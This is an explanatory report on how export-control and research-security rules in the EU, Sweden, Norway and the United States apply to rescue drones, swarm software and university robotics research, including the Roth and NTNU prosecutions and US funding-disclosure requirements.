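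Whether software needs a licence depends mostly on the hardware it is written for. Entries 9D001, 9D002 and 9D004 cover programs specially designed or modified to develop, produce or operate a listed drone, and 9E001 covers the related technology. A search planner written for one listed quadcopter would probably fall under 9D004. The case is weaker for a planner that runs equally well on boats and ground robots, because it was not specially designed for the drone. American regulations define "specially designed" at length, but the EU regulation does not define it, so national authorities have to interpret it.

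Navigation software is an exception, because the list separately covers programs specially designed to bring a system up to the accuracy thresholds in entry 7A003. Researchers who improve a boat's position estimate, as the team at Gränsö did with depth and magnetic maps, would need to compare their results with those thresholds before sending the code outside the EU.

### Swarms and self-steering boats

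According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, paragraph VIII(h)(12) of the US Munitions List covers flight control and vehicle management systems for drones "with swarming capability". The entry describes these as drones that interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". Coordinated targeting also counts if the drones are armed. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a set of amendments that took effect in September 2025, did not change the entry.

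That wording doesn't require a military design or customer. A light show in which hundreds of drones follow a stored script probably isn't covered, because the drones don't adapt. Rescue swarms are harder to classify. If one drone's battery runs low and the others divide up the rest of its area, they may be adapting to a change in the "operational" environment even though nobody is threatening them. Flying parallel strips over a hillside may or may not count as a formation. It is also unclear whether a swarm acts "without human input" when an operator approved the plan before take-off, as the operator does in the delegation framework at Gränsö. An American developer who is unsure may ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination.

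The European lists appear to have no entry that names swarms. In Sweden, a swarm controller becomes military equipment if it was specially designed or modified for military use, so the same program could be a munition under American rules and ordinary civilian software under Swedish ones. The contest entry by the Swedish institute RISE, whose drones coordinate by radio and reprioritise targets in flight, would be a candidate for the American entry if an American university had built it. So would SwarmOS, if its developers achieve what they have planned.

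If a Swedish laboratory builds a controller from the US Munitions List into its robot, it needs American permission to send the robot to a third country, however small the controller's share of the robot's value. For goods under the EAR, by contrast, there is usually a minimum share, often 25%, below which American rules no longer apply.

A similar entry for boats, paragraph VI(f)(4), covers control systems for autonomous vessels that can perceive their surroundings, avoid fixed and moving hazards and obey the rules of the road without a human. Any rescue boat that steers itself safely through a harbour has to do all of this. The entry itself is not limited to warships or "special naval equipment", but the category's title refers to them, so a developer could argue that a lifeboat falls outside it.

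The Department of State affirmed in January 2025 that it applies the same criteria to ground robots as to other vehicles when deciding what counts as a munition. A legged robot with a camera is therefore not a munition unless somebody arms it, armours it or equips it for a specific military function.

Funding can also put a drone on the munitions list. Paragraph VIII(f) covers developmental aircraft that the Department of Defense pays for, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military applications. Aircraft already in production are also exempt, as are those released by a State Department ruling. A university that plans to build a new drone with DARPA money should read the contract before its engineers start work. Identifying the drone there as being for both civil and military use could spare the university years of arms-export paperwork, although it wouldn't release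 a swarm controller or anything else that the list names separately.

### A 45-minute quadcopter in both systems

Suppose a Swedish company and an American company each sell the same search system to a civilian mountain rescue service in Chile. The system consists of quadcopters, thermal cameras and software. Each quadcopter can fly for 45 minutes, beyond the operator's sight, in gusts of 50 km/h, and its camera takes nine pictures a second. The software divides the search area among several drones, but an operator approves every change to the plan.

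The company should first check whether the system is on a control list. In Sweden, a quadcopter with 45 minutes of endurance is listed if it can handle gusts of at least 46.3 km/h (12.9 metres per second), so one built for 15 metres per second is listed, but one that can handle only 12 is not. The company's quadcopter meets the threshold, so it is in 9A012, and its search software is probably in 9D004. In the United States the quadcopter is also in 9A012, but because its endurance is under three hours, it needs a licence only for a few countries. The camera, which takes nine pictures a second, is exempt in both Sweden and the United States.

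Nobody designed the system for military use, so the military lists don't apply on that ground. The American company also has to consider the swarm entry. It can reasonably argue that its drones don't act without human input, because they wait for a human to approve each change.

The rest depends mostly on the destination. Chile is neither in the EU nor covered by an EU general licence, so the Swedish company must apply for an individual one. It wouldn't need a licence to sell to a German fire brigade, because nearly all dual-use goods move freely within the EU. To sell to a Norwegian one, it could use a general licence called EU001, which also covers the United States, Britain, Japan and a few other countries. The American company can ship to Chile without a licence, which it couldn't do before August.

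Finally, the company has to find out who will use the drones and for what. A rescue service that searches for climbers raises no concern, but the Swedish authority will still want to know how likely the drones are to end up with somebody else.

Changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| What changes | From Sweden to Chile | From the United States to Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Individual licence | No licence |
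| Endurance falls to 25 minutes | No licence | No licence |
| Endurance rises to 3½ hours | Individual licence | Licence |
| The camera takes 30 pictures a second | Individual licence, camera included | Probably a licence |
| The drones coordinate and adapt without a human | Individual licence | Probably a State Department licence |
| The Chilean army buys the same system | Individual licence, with harder questions | No licence |
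| The company adds a feature that only armies want | Licence for military equipment | Licence under a stricter entry |

The army can get the same American drone as the rescue service without a licence, because a military buyer doesn't make a drone military equipment. But BIS has said that a drone needs review under 9A610, an entry for less sensitive military aircraft, if its maker adds even one feature for a military customer that a civilian version wouldn't also have. An encrypted military radio would be an example. BIS also thinks that some drones capable of "military reconnaissance, surveillance, or combat support" belong under 9A610. This is worrying for rescue companies because a drone that finds people in a forest can do reconnaissance, but the test is still whether the maker designed it for a military purpose.

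Sweden requires permission to send military equipment abroad, even to another EU state. A company that modified its rescue drone for military use would therefore need permission to send it to Germany, although it could send the rescue version there freely.

On the day of the August rule, President Trump also imposed tariffs on imported drones. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) reports a rate of 100% for drones with thermal imagers, capped at 15% for EU products if importers can certify where substantially all the critical components come from. For a Swedish company that wants to sell to an American fire brigade, the tariff may be a bigger problem than either country's export rules.

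### Catch-all rules and the Swedish authority

The lists can't include everything that a weapons programme might buy. Article 4 of the EU regulation therefore lets authorities require a licence for an unlisted item in three situations:

- The item may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them.
- It may have a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo.
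- It may be for use as a part in military goods that somebody exported from the EU without permission.

An exporter needs a licence if the authority informs it that an item may be for one of these uses. An exporter that already knows this must tell the authority and wait for a decision. National law determines what an exporter must do if it only suspects such a use. The Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium require a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds for suspicion (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

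"Military end-use" is defined narrowly. It mainly covers building an item into military goods, or using it to develop, produce or maintain them. The rule clearly applies if an army under embargo wants to put an unlisted rescue camera into an armoured vehicle, but the wording doesn't obviously cover its soldiers flying an unlisted 25-minute quadcopter over a hill. Sanctions often restrict such exports anyway, as with the EU's ban on all drone exports to Russia, so the gap matters mostly for embargoed countries with lighter sanctions.

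An American export rule covers military users as well as military uses. WSGR lists Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua and Venezuela as countries where sellers of these drones must check carefully for military users or uses. The August rule extended this coverage to the low-endurance drones, their software and their technology. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) describes this as an attempt to avoid creating loopholes for military procurement.

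In Sweden, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP) licenses military equipment and almost all dual-use goods, except nuclear items, which go to the radiation safety authority. A company that turns a rescue drone into a military one therefore still applies to ISP, but under a different law. ISP can refuse a licence, attach conditions, or inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs one. Exporters must normally provide information about the end user. A university is also an exporter when it ships a robot to a field trial in Chile or emails the control software there, although published research has exemptions.

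Much of this depends on the exporter's honesty and competence. ISP can't inform a laboratory about a suspicious buyer if it has never heard of the sale, and a robotics professor may not know that a 45-minute battery matters for licensing. Somebody at the university could list its drones' endurance, gust limits and camera speeds in about an hour, which would make most of the questions above easy to answer.

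### Do hardware thresholds still make sense?

Critics can argue that the lists control the wrong features. In the simple search model, perfect coordination could replace more than half of the drones, but 9A012 has thresholds for flight time and none for coordination. A person detector has no entry of its own either. An army that wants autonomy could buy unlisted quadcopters and get its software elsewhere without exceeding any threshold.

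The hardware thresholds also go out of date. Fox reports that drones at the old American thresholds had become readily available around the world, and according to Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS concluded that many of the traditional measures no longer mark a meaningful difference for national security. BIS raised the endurance threshold from 30 minutes to three hours, which suggests the old one was far out of date. The old thresholds may not have stopped much trade anyway, since BIS expected the January change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

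The best argument for keeping hardware thresholds is that people can check them. A customs officer can look up a drone's endurance, and two engineers who measure it will get about the same answer, but they might disagree about whether a swarm adapts in real time. Software can also change after the sale. A company could export drones that need human approval for every move, then later send an update that removes this requirement. The update would need its own licence if it were on a control list, but customs officers wouldn't see it cross the border.

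Good thermal cameras and navigation units are also difficult to make, so an embargoed army that can't buy them may have to do without them. But anyone can copy software for free, so once a search program is on the internet, an export control on it mostly burdens people who obey the law.

The State Department has tried to define autonomy in measurable terms for underwater vehicles. Since September 2025, the US Munitions List has covered uncrewed underwater vehicles above 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kg) that can operate for more than 24 hours, or travel more than 70 nautical miles, without human interaction. The department reasoned that orders for a military or intelligence mission are typically out of date after about a day, so a vehicle that works alone for longer has to notice changes around it and adapt. The distance limit is roughly how far a vehicle would travel in 24 hours at three knots.

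This entry is much clearer than the swarm entry, but it still covered civilian machines. Commenters told the State Department that it would cover some of Kongsberg's HUGIN vehicles, which oceanographers and the oil and gas industry use. The department kept the entry but created an exemption for certain civil uses of vehicles up to 8,000 pounds. A year later, it further narrowed the controls on certain underwater vehicles through an interim rule, in force since 19 October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring.

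A similar rule for flying swarms could be based on both the number of drones and how long they can work together without instructions. A rescue team could then tell whether it needed a licence, which it can't from the present wording. But a developer could easily get around the rule by adding a button that the operator has to press every ten minutes, and someone would soon automate the presses with a script. The August rule relies more on checking the customer, which works only if the seller knows who the customer really is.

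## When teaching, publishing or sharing research counts as an export

Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. A Swedish laboratory that needs a licence to ship a quadcopter to Chile may also need one to email the design files there. A professor can export technology by explaining it to a foreign student in a US classroom. The Norwegian foreign ministry explains why knowledge is controlled in its guide to technology exports, *Veileder for eksport av teknologi* (2025). Someone who obtains a controlled item may be able to copy parts of it, but someone who knows how to make it can produce any number of them. Knowledge also can't be recalled once it has been shared.

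Without exemptions, these controls would cover much of the everyday work of robotics departments. Governments therefore exempt most open research. The American exemption depends mainly on whether researchers are free to publish, while the main European one depends on the purpose of the research.

### The American exclusion for fundamental research

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using open American science to build better weapons. President Reagan settled the government's position in September 1985 with a directive, NSDD-189, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Those results were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security required secrecy, the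 government was supposed to classify the work.

The export regulations now contain legal versions of this policy. In the EAR, which cover dual-use items, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* excludes from control technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion applies to any subject, so a planner for a rescue swarm can qualify even though it is applied research and an army would want it.

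The EAR also do not cover material a university teaches in a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory, or nearly everything already public. A paper counts as published if anyone can subscribe to the journal, attend the conference or open the web page. A draft sent to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers also counts, provided the authors intend to make it public if the journal accepts it.

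The exclusion is narrower under the ITAR, which cover military items. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) limits it to accredited universities in the United States, so neither a company like Exyn nor a Swedish university could rely on it. The same section defines the public domain as information that "is published", whereas under the EAR an intention to publish is enough. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may fall outside the ITAR exclusion until a government agency approves their release. The ITAR clause mentions only information, while the EAR clauses also name software. This is awkward for swarm researchers, because the US Munitions List has an entry for swarm controllers.

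### How a laboratory loses the exclusion

A laboratory usually loses the exclusion by signing a contract, and often the person who signs isn't thinking about exports at all. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* lists the terms to look out for, and these matter most at a testbed:

- The sponsor can approve or block publications. A short delay to file a patent does no harm, and neither does a review that only takes out the sponsor's own confidential information.
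- The team agrees to limit who may take part, for example to American citizens.
- The team, or a company it works with, decides to keep some of the results secret.

The exclusion covers research results, but not controlled designs or source code that a company supplies in confidence. A team can therefore be free to publish its results and still need a licence before it shows the company's files to a foreign colleague.

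Results can regain the exclusion once the restrictions on them expire. Under the EAR, a contract that only reminds researchers to obey export law doesn't count as a restriction, but a government right to withhold permission to publish a paper does. Military funding doesn't remove the exclusion by itself. The Department of Defense told its managers this in a memorandum on contracted research, which the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

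Research that loses the exclusion has to be checked against the control lists, as a company's work would be, but it may not need a licence. The exclusion covers information and software, not the robot itself, so a team that publishes all its code must still check whether its drone needs a licence to go abroad.

### Deemed exports

American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

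Under the EAR, the export counts as going to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Under the ITAR, it counts as going to every country where the person has ever held citizenship and any country of permanent residence. A student born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Iranian and Canadian under the ITAR. The university needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to the country in question.

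Discussing controlled technology or source code with someone counts as releasing it, as does letting them see a machine that reveals it. Watching a drone take off normally reveals neither. The EAR's deemed-export rule also doesn't cover compiled programs, so a foreign student can often run software even if she isn't allowed to read its source code.

### The European rules

The EU regulation covers electronic transfers out of the Union. A laboratory in Linköping exports listed technology if it emails the files to Chile, describes the technology in enough detail over the telephone, or gives someone in Chile access to the folder. But the EU has no general deemed-export rule, so explaining the technology to a Chilean student in Linköping normally isn't an export. If she then sends her notes to Chile, that is an export.

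Rules on technical assistance fill part of this gap. Technical assistance includes training, advice and passing on practical skills. It needs a licence if it concerns a listed item and the authorities inform the provider that it may serve one of the purposes in the catch-all rules. A provider who already knows this must report it. The rules also cover helping a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. They clearly apply to a guest on a three-week visit, but the regulation doesn't define "temporarily", so they may not apply to a doctoral student with a four-year contract and a Swedish address.

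Two exemptions protect most academic work. One covers information in the public domain, meaning it is already available without restrictions on further distribution. The other covers basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. Only the public-domain exemption applies to software.

The rescue swarm planner, which easily qualified in the United States, is harder to exempt here. Its practical purpose makes it hard to classify as basic research, so its authors have to rely on the public-domain exemption, which doesn't apply until the planner is public. They might therefore need a licence to email a listed but unfinished version to a co-author in Chile.

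| | US dual-use rules (EAR) | US military rules (ITAR) | EU dual-use rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published information | Nearly all outside the rules | Outside the rules | Exempt |
| Unpublished university research | Outside the rules if the team is free to publish and means to | Unclear | Exempt if it is basic research, but not software |
| Explaining listed technology to a foreign student in the laboratory | Export to her latest country | Export to all her countries, past citizenships included | Normally not an export |

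The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) gives universities and research institutes non-binding guidance on export control. It recommends much the same system that exporting companies use, in which someone takes responsibility for export control, trains staff, checks projects and partners, and keeps records. While drafting the guidance, the Commission found that most institutions were only starting to invest in such a system.

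The guidance also uses technology readiness levels to help researchers judge whether their work is still basic. A proof of how many messages a group of robots must exchange to agree on a plan would be at level 1 and have a good claim to being basic research. Most work at outdoor testbeds is too far up the scale for that. The levels are only a rough aid, because a project can be at an early stage and still have an obvious practical aim, as most early work on rescue robots does.

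Norway, like the United States, has a deemed-export rule. It is outside the EU and uses the EU's lists, but it treats a transfer of listed technology to a foreign citizen in Norway as an export to that person's country. In 2025 the government exempted transfers inside Norway to citizens of EU, EEA and NATO countries, according to the law firm Brækhus' *Dual Use, Double Risk*.

Under the United Kingdom's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, students and researchers from most countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they start postgraduate work in certain sensitive subjects. EU and American citizens are among those exempt. This leaves the vetting to officials, who may know something about the applicant's former institute, rather than to a robotics professor.

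### J. Reece Roth and the Air Force drone

The best-known American case about a professor involves J. Reece Roth, who taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and specialised in plasma, or electrically charged gas. In 2004 the US Air Force gave Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company in which he owned a small share, a contract to develop plasma actuators to help control small military drones. These devices change how air flows over a wing. Roth worked on the project as a consultant.

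Roth proposed two of his graduate students for the second phase, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. Judge Boyce Martin recounts in *United States v. Roth* (2011) that the original plan was for Bonds to handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But according to the prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, in *Government's Trial Brief*, from about July 2005 Bonds emailed his weekly reports to Dai with Roth's consent. Dai also used the Force Stand, a device the company had built to measure the actuators' forces, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, received a detailed explanation of it during a tour of the laboratory.

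In spring 2006 Roth wanted Nourgostar to take over from Dai, who was about to graduate. The company objected, and Roth went to the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. She concluded that the project's data were controlled and warned him not to take any on his coming trip to China. He took a printed weekly report, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop with a proposal to DARPA that contained controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account. The prosecutors wrote that when border officers inspected Roth on his return, he was also carrying a printout of Witherspoon's warning.

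In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and wire fraud. He received four years in prison, according to the Justice Department.

On appeal, Roth argued that his work had no connection with a military aircraft, because the next tests would use a commercial one. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in January 2011. It held that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone, including the early data and the Force Stand. Roth also argued that he could be guilty only if he knew the items were on the US Munitions List. The court decided that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful.

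Roth had told Witherspoon that his subject was in the public domain. The general physics largely was, but the measurements from this project were not, and publishing papers about plasma didn't change that. Martin's opinion doesn't analyse the ITAR's fundamental research exclusion, but the exclusion couldn't have helped Roth because it doesn't cover government-funded research with controls like the ones in this contract. The contract barred foreign nationals from the work and restricted its data, and Roth had signed the subcontract that repeated those controls.

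The Roth case, which university trainers like to use to frighten professors, is less frightening in detail. Roth had written in his project plan that the work was subject to export controls, and both the company and his university then told him the same. The jury instructions ruled out convicting him for an honest mistake. Regulators can still impose civil penalties for mistakes, but a roboticist who shares open code with a foreign student in good faith is in a very different position from Roth.

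### A microscope in Trondheim

In a later case, by contrast, trial judges sentenced a German-Iranian professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) to eight months in prison. He had invited four Iranian guest researchers, who used a scanning electron microscope in his laboratory around the start of 2019. Companies have sold such microscopes since the 1960s, but this one was on the dual-use list and he had no licence. The judges thought the guests could have used it to study metal alloys with military applications, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

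The appeal court acquitted him in December 2023. According to Brækhus, it found that the exemptions for basic research and publicly available information covered the use of the microscope. So the exemptions did protect him, but only a year after his conviction and well after he had lost his job. A robotics professor who follows the case might reasonably decide not to host guest researchers at all.

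### Three moments at a testbed

Suppose an Iranian doctoral student at an American university wants to join a swarm trial. She may read the swarm's code and help to improve it without a licence if the code comes from open research and falls under the EAR. If the sponsor has limited the project to American citizens, the exclusion for open research no longer applies, and somebody has to check the code against the control lists. If the controller falls under the ITAR's swarm entry, the answer is uncertain even for an open project, because her colleagues would be sharing unpublished code and the ITAR also restrict "defense services", which include helping a foreigner to develop or use a military item. A cautious university would ask the State Department for a ruling before the trial, but the student might graduate before the ruling arrived.

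In Sweden, her participation wouldn't normally count as an export, but she would need to be careful about opening the code repository on a visit home. In Norway, showing her technology that is both listed and unpublished would count as an export to Iran. Sanctions against Iran could restrict the work in all three countries.

Next, a company lends the team a restricted sensor, such as a thermal camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Lending it within the country isn't an export, and the student can usually look at its pictures because they reveal little about how to build the sensor. The risk comes from material supplied with it, such as calibration software or design notes under a confidentiality agreement. The simplest solution is to keep the sensor sealed and have a company engineer maintain it. Saab's boat joined the Gränsö arena in a similar way, accepting commands without revealing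 its software.

American law can still apply to a sensor after it leaves the United States. If an American company gives a Swedish laboratory controlled source code that isn't public, and the laboratory shows it to the Iranian student, US regulations treat this as a re-export to Iran. The exceptions mostly cover regular employees and have further conditions. A Swedish professor could therefore break American law by doing something in Sweden that Swedish law allows, and would probably learn of the rule only from the loan agreement, if at all.

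Finally, the team posts its code. Under the EAR, posting ordinary software on an open website takes it outside the regulations, without prior approval. Exceptions apply to encryption software, which must meet extra conditions, and to files that let a machine produce a firearm. A swarm program with its own encrypted radio link should therefore get a separate check. Putting code in a private repository that only the project's partners can open doesn't count as publication.

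It isn't settled whether researchers can place code controlled under the ITAR in the public domain just by posting it. The ITAR lists release "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency" as one route into the public domain. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which later heard Roth's appeal, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide how far the government may restrict code for national security.

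European law has a similar gap. The exemption covers software that is already available, so it may not cover the first upload, which makes the program available to people outside the Union. In 2013 a Dutch court held that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed an export licence to publish research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. A higher court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. The developers of SwarmOS, the planned Swedish operating system for swarms, would be wise to classify their software before they release it, since doing so afterwards would be of little practical use.

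### What the controls cost and what they protect

The security worry is real, and some recent cases are closer to rescue robotics than Roth's. An employee of the Universities Space Research Association, an American research organisation, sold flight-control software to a restricted Chinese university through an intermediary and invented evidence that he had checked the buyer. He received 20 months in prison in 2023, according to the Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association*. The department decided not to prosecute the association, which had reported him.

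In May 2026 the FBI charged Chuan Wang, a visiting scholar at the University of Michigan in 2012, with lying to border officers. DroneXL (2026) reported that he had gone to Michigan to research aircraft wing design, and that the FBI alleges he later co-founded a company that builds drones for the Chinese military. Supporters of stricter controls fear exactly this kind of career, but the charge doesn't allege an illegal export, and if his work at Michigan was open research, sharing it with him was probably legal. The case is better evidence that knowledge moves with people than that deemed-export rules would stop that movement.

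The rules can keep universities from hiring foreign researchers, but the size of this effect is hard to measure. In 2022 NTNU's technology faculties received 234 job applications from Iran, China and Russia and hired one person, according to Forskerforum, a Norwegian magazine for researchers. Most applicants for academic jobs are rejected anyway, so without a comparison with other foreign applicants, this figure doesn't show how much the rules mattered. Clearer evidence comes from the Norwegian research group Norce, which openly decided in 2023 not to hire people from "red countries".

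Even a small risk can justify some checks, but a blanket refusal is a crude one. Suppose one in a hundred of those 234 applicants, an invented figure, would have passed something useful to an army. Refusing them all would keep out those two or three, along with more than 230 people who had done nothing wrong. The faculties would also lose the others' knowledge. Checking which military institutes an applicant has worked for would probably catch more of the risk and do less harm, although a determined agent could lie about it.

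The pressure on American universities is growing. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that in October 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 of them to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk their federal funding, and that some have cut ties in response. This isn't an export control, but losing a foreign partner has much the same effect on a university whichever rule caused it. Export penalties have also grown, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The one large example it highlights is a software company that paid $95 million. In *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for CSIS, Powers (2026) says the bureau is putting more effort into enforcement and engaging less with industry. If universities also get less advice, their lawyers will probably tell them to refuse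 whatever looks doubtful.

The fundamental research exclusion seems the most sensible part of the system. Hiding a search planner from a student for three months protects very little if the team is about to publish it. The case for control is much stronger for a company's unpublished sensor designs, or for measurements from a military drone. The European test of purpose is harder to defend for robotics, because a rescue project has a practical aim almost by definition, so a team can fail the test even if it is fully open about its work.

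International rescue teams have the least time to deal with export rules. The American government can take up to 90 days to decide on a licence application, while people trapped under rubble rarely survive for more than about a week. Temporary-export exceptions cover some equipment, but they don't necessarily allow a team to share controlled source code with a local engineer who is trying to make two countries' drones work together. There is no known count of rescue missions delayed by export rules. The effect may be small, or teams may leave equipment at home when they are unsure whether they can export it. A team can avoid most of the problem by using published code and cameras below the control thresholds, and by applying before a disaster for licences to export to the countries where it expects to work.

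## What researchers must disclose about their funding

Export controls apply to what a laboratory sends out. Governments also want to know what funding and other support it receives, because a professor with a second employer abroad might pass on results without thinking of it as an export. Measures against unwanted foreign influence on research and unwanted transfer of its results are usually called research security, and in the United States many of them involve filling in forms.

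### The memorandum and the two common forms

The American system grew out of National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021. Officials worried that some scientists with federal grants were also working for Chinese programmes they hadn't disclosed. Each agency had its own forms, so researchers could easily leave something out by accident, and it was hard to prove that an omission was deliberate. The memorandum directed agencies to standardise their questions and to require a research security programme at any institution that gets more than $50 million a year in federal science money.

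The National Science Foundation (NSF) looks after the resulting forms, which NSF's *Pre- and Post-award Disclosures Relating to the Biographical Sketch* links to along with guidance on who discloses what. There are two:

- The biographical sketch lists a researcher's posts, including unpaid, visiting and honorary ones.
- The "current and pending (other) support" form lists the research funding she has or has applied for, how much of her time each project takes, and help in kind, such as staff that somebody else pays.

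The lead researcher and other key people fill in both forms, and the university sends them to the agency with the proposal. They also have to report changes after the award. NC State's *Disclosures in Federal Agency Forms* points out that they must report domestic ties as well as foreign ones. But a gift with no conditions attached doesn't have to go on the support form, so a company that sets no written conditions can be left off it.

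Agencies have been slow to adopt the common forms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, has used them only since 25 January 2026, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV, 2025). COGR, an association of research universities, lists DARPA as using the NSF's version in its *Quick Reference Table of Current and Upcoming Federal Agency Requirements/Tools*.

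A researcher signs the forms to certify that they are accurate. If they aren't, the agency can reject the proposal, end the grant or bar her from future grants. Deliberately lying on the forms is a crime. The government can also sue the university under the False Claims Act and recover three times its losses, plus penalties.

Stanford University reached a $1.9 million settlement with the Justice Department in October 2023 over undisclosed foreign funding. The department alleged that 16 proposals to the Army, Navy, Air Force, NASA and NSF had left out foreign support that 12 Stanford professors were receiving or expecting. The settlement included no finding of liability, and because the allegations concerned missing disclosures, the case is not evidence that any research leaked.

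### Talent programmes and compulsory training

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federal research awards. Researchers must certify when they apply, and every year during an award, that they don't belong to one.

The definition has two parts, and a programme must meet both. First, the researcher must receive something of value, which can be as little as free travel or an honorific title, in exchange for at least one of nine things. These include handing over unpublished data without permission, recruiting other researchers and hiding the arrangement from the researcher's employer. Second, the sponsor must be based in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or appear on a US government list of problematic institutions and programmes. The definition therefore excludes a well-paid visiting professorship in Switzerland, whatever its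 terms, and an honorary title from a Chinese university that comes with none of the nine conditions.

The act also requires researchers to take research security training within the 12 months before they apply. NASA began to enforce this on 5 August 2026, when it added a certification to its versions of the common forms (NASA (2026)). Researchers who haven't done the training can't truthfully sign the form, so they can't apply.

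### What universities report about foreign money

Universities must themselves report foreign gifts and contracts under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act once the total from a single source reaches $250,000 in a calendar year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2026). A university with three $100,000 contracts from Saab in one year would therefore have to report them. The reports go to the Department of Education by the end of January and July each year, and the State Department has helped run the system since February 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Department of Education Partners with Department of State on HEA Section 117* (2026).

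The penalty in Section 117 itself is mild. The government can sue to force a university to report and, if the failure was wilful, recover the cost of enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump tried to make non-compliance more expensive by ordering agencies to make federal grants conditional on compliance, so that the False Claims Act would apply.

US universities disclosed 8,300 foreign funding transactions worth $5.2 billion in 2025, an average of about $630,000 each (Arab News, *Trump administration steps up efforts to scrutinize foreign funding of universities*, 2026). For the year to July 2026 the total was about $9 billion, of which $900 million, or roughly 10%, came from "countries of concern" (IANS, *US flags $900 million in university funding from 'countries of concern'*, 2026). In July 2026 CBS News used such disclosures to identify money from organisations on US government watch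 lists (*Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*).

The courts are now deciding how much outsiders should learn about funding. The Association of American Universities sued to stop the Department of Education from publishing the names of foreign donors, and on 13 November 2026 a federal judge, Tanya Chutkan, blocked the release (McClallen (2026), in *Judge Blocks Education Department From Releasing Names of Top Foreign Donors*). The order is preliminary, so the department may still win (NASFAA, *AAU Wins Preliminary Injunction and Stay in Lawsuit*). Four days after the ruling, the Education and State departments wrote to university leaders asking for "heightened vigilance" over research (Zuloaga (2026), in *Columbia reviews federal call to ‘safeguard’ research from ‘foreign interference’*).

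The departments also want Congress to pass the DETERRENT Act, which would rewrite Section 117. The House passed it in March 2025 by 241 votes to 169. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *House Passes Bill Impacting Financial Contributions* says the bill would lower the reporting threshold to $50,000, and to zero in some cases. ISGAP's *Coalition of 26 Major Organizations Urges Congress to Pass the DETERRENT Act* (2026), a campaign statement for the bill, says it would also replace the two yearly reports with one, introduce fines and make some staff report their own foreign gifts. The Senate's version adds protection for the identities of staff and students. The bill was still not law in mid-November 2026.

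Congress dropped a harsher proposal, the SAFE Research Act, from the defence bill it passed in December 2025. The act would have denied federal science money to researchers who had recently worked with institutions in rival countries. A similar bill, which would defund universities with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, was gaining support in June 2026 (Rodriguez, 2026, *Bill to Defund Universities With CCP Ties Gains Momentum in Congress*).

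### The Defense Department's risk matrix

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, goes further than the civilian agencies. Its programme managers check each fundamental research proposal they want to fund against a table of risks. The department has updated the table every year since 2023, and the latest version took effect within 60 days of its release on 9 March 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

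Researchers don't fill in the matrix. Reviewers do, from the disclosure forms and from whatever else they find, such as publications, CVs and social media posts. The Department of War (2026) sorts what they find under four headings:

| | Rules out funding | Funding needs safeguards if it happened in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | The researcher is in a malign one | She was in one, or her co-authors are |
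| Funding | Nothing | Money from a country or entity of concern |
| Patents | Nothing | Results of US-funded work patented abroad first, in some cases |
| Listed entities | The project involves one, or money goes to or from one | She, or a co-author, is affiliated with one |

The department calls the safeguards "mitigation" and decides on them case by case. A researcher might, for example, have to give up a post abroad or report more often. Co-authorship with someone at a listed university calls for mitigation but shouldn't be a reason to reject a proposal. Foreign collaboration without any of these factors needs no mitigation.

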